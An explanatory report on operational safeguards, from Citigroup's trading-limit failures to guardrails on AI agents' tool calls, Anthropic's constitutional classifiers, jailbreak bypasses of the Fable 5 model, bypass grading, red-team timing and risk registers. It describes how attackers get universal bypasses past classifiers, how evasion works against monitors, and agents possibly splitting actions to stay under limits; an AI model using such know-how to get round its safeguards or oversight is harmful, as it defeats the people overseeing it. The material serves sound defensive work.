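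Citigroup's hard blocks stopped individual orders above $2 billion, but the average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion. The bank's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, which was $4 billion by 2022. London had only a $100 million soft block. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the basket would have cancelled every order.

Citigroup added this limit within two weeks and cut the limit per order to $250 million. The lower limit per order would not have been enough on its own, because 349 orders of just under $250 million add up to $87 billion.

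A limit based on normal trading volume would also have cancelled the whole basket. Citigroup had a hard block at 95% of a share's average daily volume, but it covered only orders that bypassed the firm's trading algorithms, and this basket went through them.

Another control had become too loose. It suspended an order when the share's price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets more volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the error. On the day of the error, this control suspended only eight orders.

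The effectiveness of a hard block also depends on who can change its limit. The PRA found that traders on another Citigroup desk had changed the maximum value in their price-quoting system about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but a trader who can raise a limit whenever it blocks them effectively has a soft block. FINRA recommends a process for approving temporary increases and returning limits to their original values.

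Soft blocks are still useful when unusual orders are often correct. FINRA advises firms to make staff record why they released a blocked order and to have a supervisor check the reasons. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether overrides were appropriate in the order-entry system later involved in the error. Clearer warnings might have helped, since one message about the total is easier to read than 711 about its parts. But the trader clicked OK even though the final box showed a total of $196 billion, so preventing a mistake of this size requires a hard limit.

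### Checks on an AI agent's tool calls

A guardrail on an AI agent's tool calls can let a call pass, return it with an explanation, block it or refer it to a person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) adds options such as changing the details of the call, reducing the agent's permissions and undoing an action.

Naik and colleagues tested this kind of guardrail on *GuardianAgentBench*, a set of 580 tasks in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. In 182 of the tasks, a tool returned something difficult to handle, such as an error, incomplete data or text containing hidden instructions. An agent passed only if it made the right tool calls in an acceptable order and gave the user an accurate answer. The best combination of model and platform scored 74.8%.

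The benchmark sorts wrong actions into five types. Here are the shares for two of the six models, both on the LlamaIndex platform:

| Failure | Example | GPT-5.2 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing call | Creating a meeting without checking for conflicts | 57% | 39% |
| Repeated call | Making the same unsuitable call again | 21% | 30% |
| Wrong tool | Looking up free slots instead of conflicts | 13% | 24% |
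| Wrong or missing details | A date in the wrong format | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong order | Cancelling an order before checking that this is allowed | 1% | 3% |

Naik and colleagues built three guardrails to check the details of each call, catch skipped steps, and catch unnecessary calls. The guardrails raised every model's score, by 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 7.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2). Each model gained less from safety instructions added to the prompt, which changed scores by −0.3 to +5.5 points.

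The headline rates, 19.9% of failures prevented and 0.5% false positives, come from only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, on one platform. The guardrails fixed 30 of its 151 failures and spoiled 2 of its 429 successes. With only two such cases, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 1.7%. At the insurer's volume, that range would mean anywhere from fewer than 100 to about 1,700 wrongly stopped claims a day.

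The most common failure, in which an agent skips a necessary call, is hard for this design to catch. The guardrail has nothing to intercept until the agent proposes another call, and if the agent finishes instead, there may not be one.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, makes all three guardrail checks, although the paper describes the guardrails as rule-based. The experiment is therefore better evidence for checking one model with another than for fixed rules. The same model also generated the tasks and judged the results, though its verdicts matched human ones in 56 of 60 sampled cases. The checks require three extra model calls before each step, and the paper doesn't report the added time or cost. An ordinary program can detect a date in the wrong format at almost no cost, so this doesn't need a language model.

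In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) insist on fixed checks for another reason. If the same action can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday, an auditor can't reproduce the decision or verify that the organisation followed its own policy. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose fixed rules for explicitly restricted actions and a language model for ambiguous ones. They haven't tested this combination, but it seems sensible, provided the model can't overrule a fixed block.

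### Which aims a rule can enforce

Many aims can't become a rule that software applies before it acts. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives four conditions for those that can. The software must be able to observe the relevant facts beforehand, the rule must give a definite answer, and the interruption must be tolerable. Checking afterwards must also be too late, since an organisation can wait for a later audit to catch mistakes that are easy to reverse.

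| The insurer's aim | Observable beforehand? | Definite rule? | Tolerable interruption? | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay more than the policy's limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard block |
| Never pay on a forged invoice | Often not | Yes | Yes | Reviewers and fraud checks |
| Confirm every repair by phone | Yes | Yes | No, it means 10,000 calls an hour | Calls for large claims only |
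| Treat policyholders fairly | Partly | No | – | Regular audits |

Koch considers a similar set of requirements for an AI agent that buys supplies for a company. Fixed rules are suitable for restricting the agent to approved suppliers and requiring human approval for purchases above €5,000. They are not suitable for ranking suppliers in a fair and contestable way, which takes judgement. An organisation that tries to turn that aim into a rule will probably enforce something narrower, such as equal numbers of orders for each supplier.

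Rules are also easier to enforce when the agent can do less. If the insurer's letter-writing agent has no access to the payment software, it needs no rules about payments. Koch proposes this method without testing it on a real system, but the conditions are a quick way to find safeguards that will be written down but not enforced.

### Rules over whole sequences of actions

Checking each action separately can miss harm that the actions cause together. In May 2021, Citigroup's software sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one share. Staff stopped the software after 1,066,493 orders, according to the PRA. A check for duplicate orders should have caught this, but a software bug had disabled the check months earlier.

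AI agents can combine permitted actions in less obvious ways. Suppose the insurer lets an agent make payments of up to $50,000 without the two approvals. The agent owes a policyholder $60,000 and makes two payments of $30,000. Each is under the limit, so the insurer pays $60,000 with no approval. Or suppose the agent is allowed to read a claimant's medical report and to email a repair firm. If details from the report end up in the email, the insurer has leaked health data.

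Kaptein and colleagues propose that each rule take into account four things: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes, and a record shared by all the organisation's agents. Ordinary access permissions use only the identity and the type of action. With the agent's history available, the insurer could write rules like these:

- Add up all payments on a claim over 30 days before applying the $50,000 limit.
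- After an agent has read health data, require approval for any email outside the company.
- Stop any task that has taken more than 200 steps.

The shared record covers cases where two agents each follow the rules. One agent might read the medical report and pass a summary to another, which writes the email. The second agent's history contains no health data, so the rule works only if the warning is passed on with the summary.

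The software can keep a few facts up to date, such as the total paid so far and whether the agent has read health data, instead of rereading the whole history each time. Tallam reports that the core of a prototype reached each decision in under ten microseconds, far less time than a language model takes to propose an action.

Kaptein and colleagues also allow rules that return a probability of a violation, p, instead of a yes or no. They combine these as

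probability of at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

With yes-or-no rules, the formula amounts to blocking any action that breaks a rule. With probabilities, the result can be misleading. If 20 rules each return 3%, the formula gives 46%, and the software may block an action that no single rule would flag. The formula also assumes that the rules are independent, although several may depend on the same fact. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that current systems return rough severity scores, not true probabilities. They recommend first running a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked.

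Their paper contains no experiments, and their company, Kyvvu, is building a system of this kind. The design also has two gaps that matter more as agents improve. An agent that can write and run code may carry out many actions within what the guardrail records as one step. The design also depends on agents not planning their actions to stay just under the limits, an assumption the paper itself calls fragile. The insurer can reduce both risks by running the agent's code in an isolated environment that can reach the payment software only through the guardrail.

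### When the check itself fails

In the Citigroup error, price data was missing, so the soft block on the basket's value displayed "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the basket's total value). The trader dismissed this message along with the others, so in practice the check failed open. Other checks failed closed when data was missing, which was one of the reasons the trading system refused seven other orders, worth $7 billion.

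Published advice for AI agents mostly favours failing closed. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends it for agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, whenever the review of their tool calls is unavailable. Kaptein and colleagues call it the only acceptable default where regulations require guarantees, and add that it needs backup copies of the guardrail and constant monitoring. None of this advice includes a measurement of the losses caused by the stoppages.

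A rough comparison is possible. Failing closed is cheaper when

share of cases the check would rightly stop × cost of each > cost of delaying one case.

Suppose the insurer's invoice check normally prevents three serious mistakes, each costing $5,000, in every 10,000 claims. The check is then worth $1.50 a claim. If an hour's delay costs $2 a claim in phone calls and overtime, the insurer should let claims through while engineers repair the check. For payments above $100,000, the check might stop one fraud in every 500 payments, with an average loss of $150,000. It is then worth $300 a payment, so the insurer should hold these payments even if each delay costs $50.

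Because longer delays do more harm, the insurer could also fail closed for the first 15 minutes and then switch to a cruder check, such as paying only claims under $1,000.

Firms can sometimes avoid the choice by using replacement data. FINRA suggests that they choose a substitute, such as the previous day's closing price, in advance in case the usual price is missing. Citigroup's software could have used the sum of the individual orders, which it displayed in the final box a moment later.

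Blocking one of two paired actions can also do damage. In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to transfer a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase in time, but didn't notice the rejected sale until trading had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million, the PRA reports. An AI agent that cancels a family's hotel booking and then hits a block on the new one would cause a similar problem. Software should check both actions before it carries out either.

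## Classifiers that screen requests and outputs

The insurer's list of permitted actions lets an AI agent draft letters, but it can't stop the agent from drafting a misleading one. A letter can quote the policy correctly and still leave a policyholder believing that she has no right to appeal. No fixed rule covers every way to mislead, so engineers use a classifier, which scores how likely each text is to belong to a forbidden category. Classifiers also screen requests to Fable 5, and Anthropic has published detailed accounts of its own classifiers.

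### From written rules to a blocked answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built its first version:

1. Staff write a constitution, a set of plain-language rules that lists permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes acquiring restricted chemicals.
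2. A language model with no training in refusing requests writes example requests and answers for both lists.
3. Software translates and rewords the examples, and a language model adds attempts to disguise forbidden requests.
4. Engineers train the classifier on all of this, together with harmless texts from contractors, which help to limit false positives.
5. They set a threshold, and any text that scores above it triggers the guardrail.

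The insurer could do the same for its letters. "Explains which clause led to the refusal" would go on the permitted list, and "calls a decision final when the policyholder can still appeal" on the restricted one. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential for limiting false refusals. Without it, the insurer's classifier might learn to flag every letter that mentions an appeal.

Anthropic's first version had two classifiers. One checked the request before the model answered. The other scored the answer after every token, estimating whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the software stopped the answer as soon as a score passed the threshold. Users could therefore read the answer as it appeared instead of waiting for a check at the end.

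The drawback is that one high score is enough to end an answer. If the scores for four tokens are 0.02, 0.10, 0.65 and 0.30 and the threshold is 0.50, the answer stops at the third token, even though the score then falls. A later version smooths the scores over a run of tokens, so a single spike usually doesn't stop the answer.

When a classifier flags a request or an answer, the software can refuse the request or, as with Fable 5, pass it to a weaker model. The insurer would probably hold the letter for a reviewer. Engineers have to test this step along with the classifier. During Anthropic's trials, a software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer. One tester who seemed to have defeated the classifier had only benefited from this error.

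### Block rates, false refusals and computing cost

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

That prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Anthropic trained a more practical version. In automated tests, the new version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to computing costs. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on this version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bug bounty in which someone did find a universal bypass.

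If the insurer screened 100,000 letters a day, holding an extra 0.38% of them would add 380 letters, or almost a tenth, to the reviewers' normal load.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the older design with three newer ones:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious bypasses per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
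|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for what it flags | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The second design scores each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless without the question. The third saves money by sending only about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. The small classifier can have many false positives because it only passes cases to the larger one rather than refusing them.

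The last design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the guarded model already computes. In the paper's example, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate model. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the software combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. According to Anthropic, this design adds about 1% to computation.

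The evidence that the new design needs much less computation is convincing, but the other gains are less certain. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in false refusals, comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The drop is only about a third when compared with the older design's 0.073% in the same paper, and both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

The evidence on bypasses is also limited. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the final design and found one serious bypass, defined as one that worked on more than five of the eight test questions. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

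### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers' thresholds low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. The margin catches some harmful requests that the classifier scores too low. It also means that a minor bypass may only give access to something harmless.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and professional testers do, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). They should allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group falls between high-risk and benign work and covers low-risk tasks that mostly help defenders, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but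 still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin.

Anthropic set a much wider margin for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Harmless and harmful work can look alike in this field. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

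The numbers in this table are hypothetical. They describe an AI company that receives 100 harmful biology requests a day and 50,000 harmless ones:

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 70 | 50 | 58% |
| Original | 0.50 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Original | 0.10 | 98 | 15,000 | 0.6% |
| Original | 0.01 | 99 | 45,000 | 0.2% |
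| Retrained | 0.01 | 99 | 6,700 | 1.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 blocks eight more harmful requests and 14,000 more harmless ones. Lowering it further to 0.01 blocks one more harmful request and 30,000 more harmless ones. This second reduction is worthwhile only if one harmful answer does more than 30,000 times as much damage as a false refusal. Help with a biological weapon might do that much damage, but a misleading letter about a burst pipe surely doesn't.

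The last row keeps the threshold but uses a better classifier, which can reduce false refusals without missing more harmful requests.

Anthropic made a change of this kind on 7 August 2026. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, so Fable 5 can now answer most of the requests that used to trigger them, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier, so Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists can't yet use the model for research.

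Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research. The announcement doesn't include the share of harmful requests each version misses, so outsiders can measure the benefit of the update but not any loss of protection.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the cautious launch. He argues that Anthropic wouldn't have released Fable without strong safeguards, so the realistic alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. This is a good argument for most users, but a weak one for biologists, who got Opus for nearly everything until August.

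Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, kept the same biology safeguards. Its cybersecurity classifiers have a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, yet Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This is possible if the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic trained them on harmful exchanges and on attacks from its own automated testers, with extra weight on long agent tasks. They still trigger more often than the classifiers on Opus 5, a less capable model.

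### The June 2026 bypass and its repair

Within days of Fable 5's launch on 9 June, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

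Anthropic then repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

As a side effect of the repair, the new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how much more. The best outside indication is the ten-point drop Mercor measured on its software engineering test.

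The 99% figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report. A fuller test of a repair would include variations that weren't in the training data, and a fixed set of harmless requests run before and after the repair. The insurer could keep a few thousand good letters for this purpose and check how many of them each new version of its classifier holds.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report at Anthropic's request without pay, thought the complaint was mistaken. Willison (2026) quotes her as saying that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that the capability "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs". The extra false positives after the repair fit her prediction. Anthropic has since moved partway towards her view by letting all users look for flaws in source code with Fable 5.1. The model still blocks searches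 for flaws in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to be working without the source.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called the severity of the bypass contested while access was still suspended. Anthropic had described the bypass as narrow and supported only by "verbal evidence", while officials cited a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic later wrote that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but this is the company's own account. Anthropic also disputed a separate public claim of a bypass that week, according to SecurityWeek.

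### Grading a bypass

The dispute might have been shorter if the company and the government had shared a scale. Anthropic proposed one afterwards, with four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the bypass into an attack
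- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the method

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass counts as informational. The June bypass would probably count as informational on Anthropic's evidence, although the government had considered it serious enough for export controls.

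Under this first criterion, a company's score depends on other companies' safeguards. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with the same automated toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports universal bypasses of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found for under $300 each. It reports none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost over $14,000. As long as a capable model with weak safeguards is available, a bypass of a well-guarded one adds little for an attacker and gets a low score. This measures added harm fairly, but it could also give every company a reason to call its own bypasses minor.

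CNAS proposed a similar scale a few days before Anthropic's. Its criteria also include whether a bypass works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agent task. Anthropic's list has no separate criterion for this, although Anthropic expects widespread abuse to occur in long agent tasks.

A scale is useful only if people report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* credits Anthropic with an unusually open reporting programme. Anyone can report a bypass of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can also tell other affected companies about it. But the programme pays nothing, and it covers only cybersecurity, so someone who bypasses the biology classifier has no equivalent way to report it.

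### How long expert testers need

A classifier's block rate is hard to interpret without knowing how hard testers tried to evade it. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cybersecurity task when testers made no attempt at evasion, SC Media reported. When Anthropic's automated attackers had 400 turns and could go back a step after each block, 5.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Those tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic had seen no successes on more realistic ones.

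Expert testers keep finding ways past classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found universal bypasses in every system it had examined by December 2025. But in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that bypassing safeguards against biological misuse took experts 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier.

That progress is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team (its group of professional attackers), reports that one model took about five hours to defeat on a narrow set of biology requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. He attributes the improvement to the companies' effort and investment, not to more capable models. An organisation that buys a model with a strong biology classifier therefore can't assume the model is equally well guarded against fraud.

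In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that finds universal bypasses even in the best-defended systems. In April, according to CNAS, AISI's testers found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports a similar time for getting hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI found a bypass for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. At the end of June, Anthropic maintained that nobody had yet found a universal bypass for Fable 5.

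These times seem hard to reconcile with Anthropic's bug bounty, in which 1,736 hours of attacks on the January paper's final design produced no universal bypass. Both the systems and the attackers differed, however. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal bypasses of the third design in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools. Hours of testing by bounty hunters are therefore weak evidence of how long a classifier would withstand the best attackers. FAR.AI similarly warns that its dollar figures assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, expertise raised the number of universal bypasses tenfold.

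### Whether a classifier shares the model's weaknesses

Most of these classifiers are language models. Anthropic trains its classifiers from Claude models, on examples that other language models wrote. A request that misleads the guarded model might therefore mislead the classifier too. CNAS argues that any classifier learns its boundary from examples and never generalises perfectly, so attackers will always find gaps.

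The usual reply is that a classifier is trained on different data and has a different position, since it only has to judge a text, not help the person who wrote it. Anthropic's results give some support to the second point. The classifier that scored whole exchanges had about half the bypass rate of the older pair, although testers found only two serious bypasses of it.

The better evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared the scores of the probe and two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had attacked a model. The two classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, and the probe's mistakes overlapped less with theirs. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

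All three learned from the same kind of data, so differences in data can't explain this result. A second model of the same type may add little. The probe did better even though it depends on the guarded model's internal numbers, probably because those numbers contain information that isn't visible in the text. But the test used existing attacks that weren't designed to defeat the combination, so the extra protection may be smaller against someone who targets both parts at once.

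Evading a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Two methods that worked against the older design reduced Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between these scores because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that do less damage.

The insurer's classifier can share a weakness with the letter-writing model even when nobody is attacking the system. If the appeal period changed from 30 days to 60 last month, and both models learned from older letters, the letter-writing model might write "30 days" and the classifier might accept it. Training a second classifier on the same letters wouldn't help, but a fixed rule that compares the letter with the current policy terms would catch the mistake.

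## Who owns a safeguard and how it is tracked

A rule that compares letters with the current policy terms works only while somebody keeps it up to date. When the appeal period changes from 30 days to 60, the legal team knows immediately, but the engineer who maintains the rule may not hear about it for months. The insurer needs a record that links each risk to its safeguard and names the person who must maintain that safeguard. Most organisations call this a risk register.

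### Scoring a risk

Engineers often look for risks with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For each step in a process, they ask how it could fail, what would cause the failure and what harm would follow. They then score how severe the harm would be, how often the failure occurs and how hard it is to detect, each from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores. A detection score of 10 means the organisation would almost certainly miss the failure.

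For the burst-pipe claim, the row might look like this:

| Step | Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholder enters the repair cost | The amount is ten times too high | Typing error or faulty web form | The system refuses a valid claim | 7 | 6 | 9 | 378 |

Detection scores 9 because nothing compares the amount with any other figure. A check against the plumber's invoice might lower the detection score to 3 and the product of the three scores to 126. The other two scores would stay the same, since people would still mistype and a wrongful refusal would do as much harm as before.

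The product is useful for comparing one risk before and after a change, but much less useful for ranking different risks. Paying $500,000 to a fraudster might score 10 × 3 × 3 = 90, while misspelling names in letters scores 2 × 9 × 8 = 144, even though the fraud risk should be fixed first. In 2019, the American and German car industries' joint FMEA handbook replaced the product with priority levels that give severity the most weight.

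The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public bodies, uses a coarser method. A team scores a risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A risk scores 5 for likelihood if its probability is above 80%, and 5 for impact if it would delay a person's access to a service by more than 24 hours.

Suppose 40 of the insurer's 100 seriously wrong decisions a day are refusals caused by a wrong repair cost. The risk scores 25, the maximum, because some such refusals are certain to happen and the policyholders wait longer than a day. If a safeguard prevented 30 of the 40, the score would still be 25, so the register should also include the number of people affected.

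### Choosing a measure and proving it twice

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, a manufacturer should first try to remove the danger through design, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training.

The insurer could remove the typing error by having software read the cost from the invoice. But software misreads some invoices, and there would be no typed amount to check its reading against. Protection is probably the better choice, so the insurer holds any claim where the typed amount is more than double the amount on the invoice. A reminder to check the number of zeros would take almost no effort to add, but people ignore reminders.

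The standard then requires the manufacturer to verify separately that the measure is in place and that it is effective, and to record both results.

For the first proof, an engineer confirms that the check is running in the live software for claims from the web form, the telephone line and brokers. For the second, the insurer takes 300 past claims with invoices, changes the repair costs to reproduce mistakes people actually make, and counts how many claims the check holds. Suppose it holds 285, or 95%. With a sample of 300, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. The insurer also runs 5,000 correct claims, and the check holds 48.

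A safeguard's owner should have to prove both that it is in place and that it works, because one doesn't guarantee the other. Citigroup's limit on single orders was in place in May 2022 and cancelled the orders it was meant to, but it was too high to stop the rest of the mistaken basket. The bank's check for duplicate orders may once have worked, but a bug had disabled it by the time the bank needed it. Training needs both proofs too. Baltimore County's school district gave investigators no attendance logs to show that it had trained its administrators, let alone evidence that the training worked.

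ISO 14971 also requires an assessment of whether a measure creates new risks and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The invoice check delays about 1,000 claims a day, most of them correct, and doesn't cover the fifth of claims that arrive without an invoice. Of the 40 wrong refusals a day, 8 have no invoice, the check misses about 2 of the rest, and reviewers wrongly refuse about 1 of the claims it holds. That leaves about 11 people a day wrongly refused, a risk that someone senior has to accept by name. That person shouldn't be the check's owner, who has an interest in calling the job finished.

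### A full register entry

The names and dates here are as fictional as the insurer:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The system refuses valid claims because the repair cost is wrong, about 40 a day |
| FMEA product | 378 before the check, 126 after it |
| Measure | Hold a claim before scoring if the typed cost is more than double the invoice |
| Destination | Reviewers' queue, about 1,000 claims a day |
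| If the check breaks | Hold claims above $100,000, let the rest through, call the engineer on duty |
| Owner | Maria Keller, head of claims controls, who may pause all automatic refusals without asking anyone |
| Deputy | Sam Osei |
| Deadline | 30 September 2026 |
| Proof that it was built | 22 September: running in the live software for web, telephone and broker claims |
| Proof that it works | 28 September: held 285 of 300 altered claims and 48 of 5,000 correct ones |
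| Remaining risk | About 11 wrong refusals a day, accepted by the director of claims on 5 October |
| Next review | 5 April 2027, or sooner if the form, model or invoice reader changes, or if daily holds leave the range of 0.5% to 3% |

Many registers contain entries like "monitor performance; owner: data team; status: open". Monitoring has no end, so the entry can stay open for years without being overdue. It gives no measure or threshold, so nobody can show that the team failed to monitor performance. If the only analyst who checked the figures leaves, the entry still looks correct because the data team still exists.

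GovTech's *Controls for agentic systems*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency, has a good rule against such entries. A control must state what action to take on what, by whom and by when, and it should be easy to validate. The page's own examples are less specific. One reads "Implement input guardrails to detect prompt injection and adversarial attacks", with no person or date. That is reasonable for a catalogue meant for many teams, but a team that copies the line into its register has to add both.

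The review date matters most for temporary changes. Citigroup loosened a control on price movements for the pandemic and left it that way for 26 months without a review. If the entry had expired after three months, someone would have had to renew the looser limit or restore the old one.

Reading entries together can reveal problems that no single owner would see. Each day, the invoice check sends reviewers 1,000 claims and the single-claim alert described earlier sends them 1,089, but the reviewers have spare capacity for only 2,000. Each owner could correctly report that the reviewers have room for the claims from their own safeguard, but with both safeguards running, the queue would grow by up to 89 claims a day.

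### What official frameworks ask for

The UK Government's toolkit lets teams use an existing register, provided people can see and update the risks, mitigations and owners. It suggests alerts for when live performance differs from pre-launch test results. It also suggests procedures for bypassing or switching off the system, with backups to keep the service running. Its questions include whether a single person is ultimately accountable for the system and its outputs, and whether those managing the risks have enough authority, staff and budget.

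NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework asks organisations to document roles, plan how they will monitor systems after launch, and make specific people responsible for overriding or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. Canada's directive on automated decisions, which binds federal departments, sorts systems into four impact levels and requires contingency plans or backup systems at the higher ones.

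GovTech sorts its controls by how much freedom a team has in applying them. Teams can't waive a Level 0 control, should adopt or sensibly adapt a Level 1 control, and should consider a Level 2 control, especially for high-risk systems. Its register covers 46 risks of AI agents. Some risks may have no known effective control, and the team must then decide whether it can accept the whole risk. It is better to list such a risk with an empty "control" column than to leave it out.

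The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of these, and it is law. For high-risk systems, its main articles on safeguards divide the work like this:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify risks, reduce them by design where possible, test the system and judge the remaining risk acceptable |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can override or stop it |
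| 15 | Provider | Make the system robust, for example with backup or fail-safe plans |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system and report serious incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life |

The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so a company should check which date now applies. The high-risk rules might not apply to the insurer, because the Act lists pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not claims for burst pipes.

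In April 2026 three American bank regulators replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011 with a less prescriptive version. In *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve says it expects the new version to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A summary by RegAlert, *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), lists clear accountability, independent challenge and vendor oversight among the guidance's main themes.

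RegAlert also wrongly states that the agencies "require" these practices. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following it.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, as the consultancy Patomak explains in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore applies to a bank's credit-scoring model but not to an agent that writes the refusal letters. The agencies plan to ask for information on generative AI and agents, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

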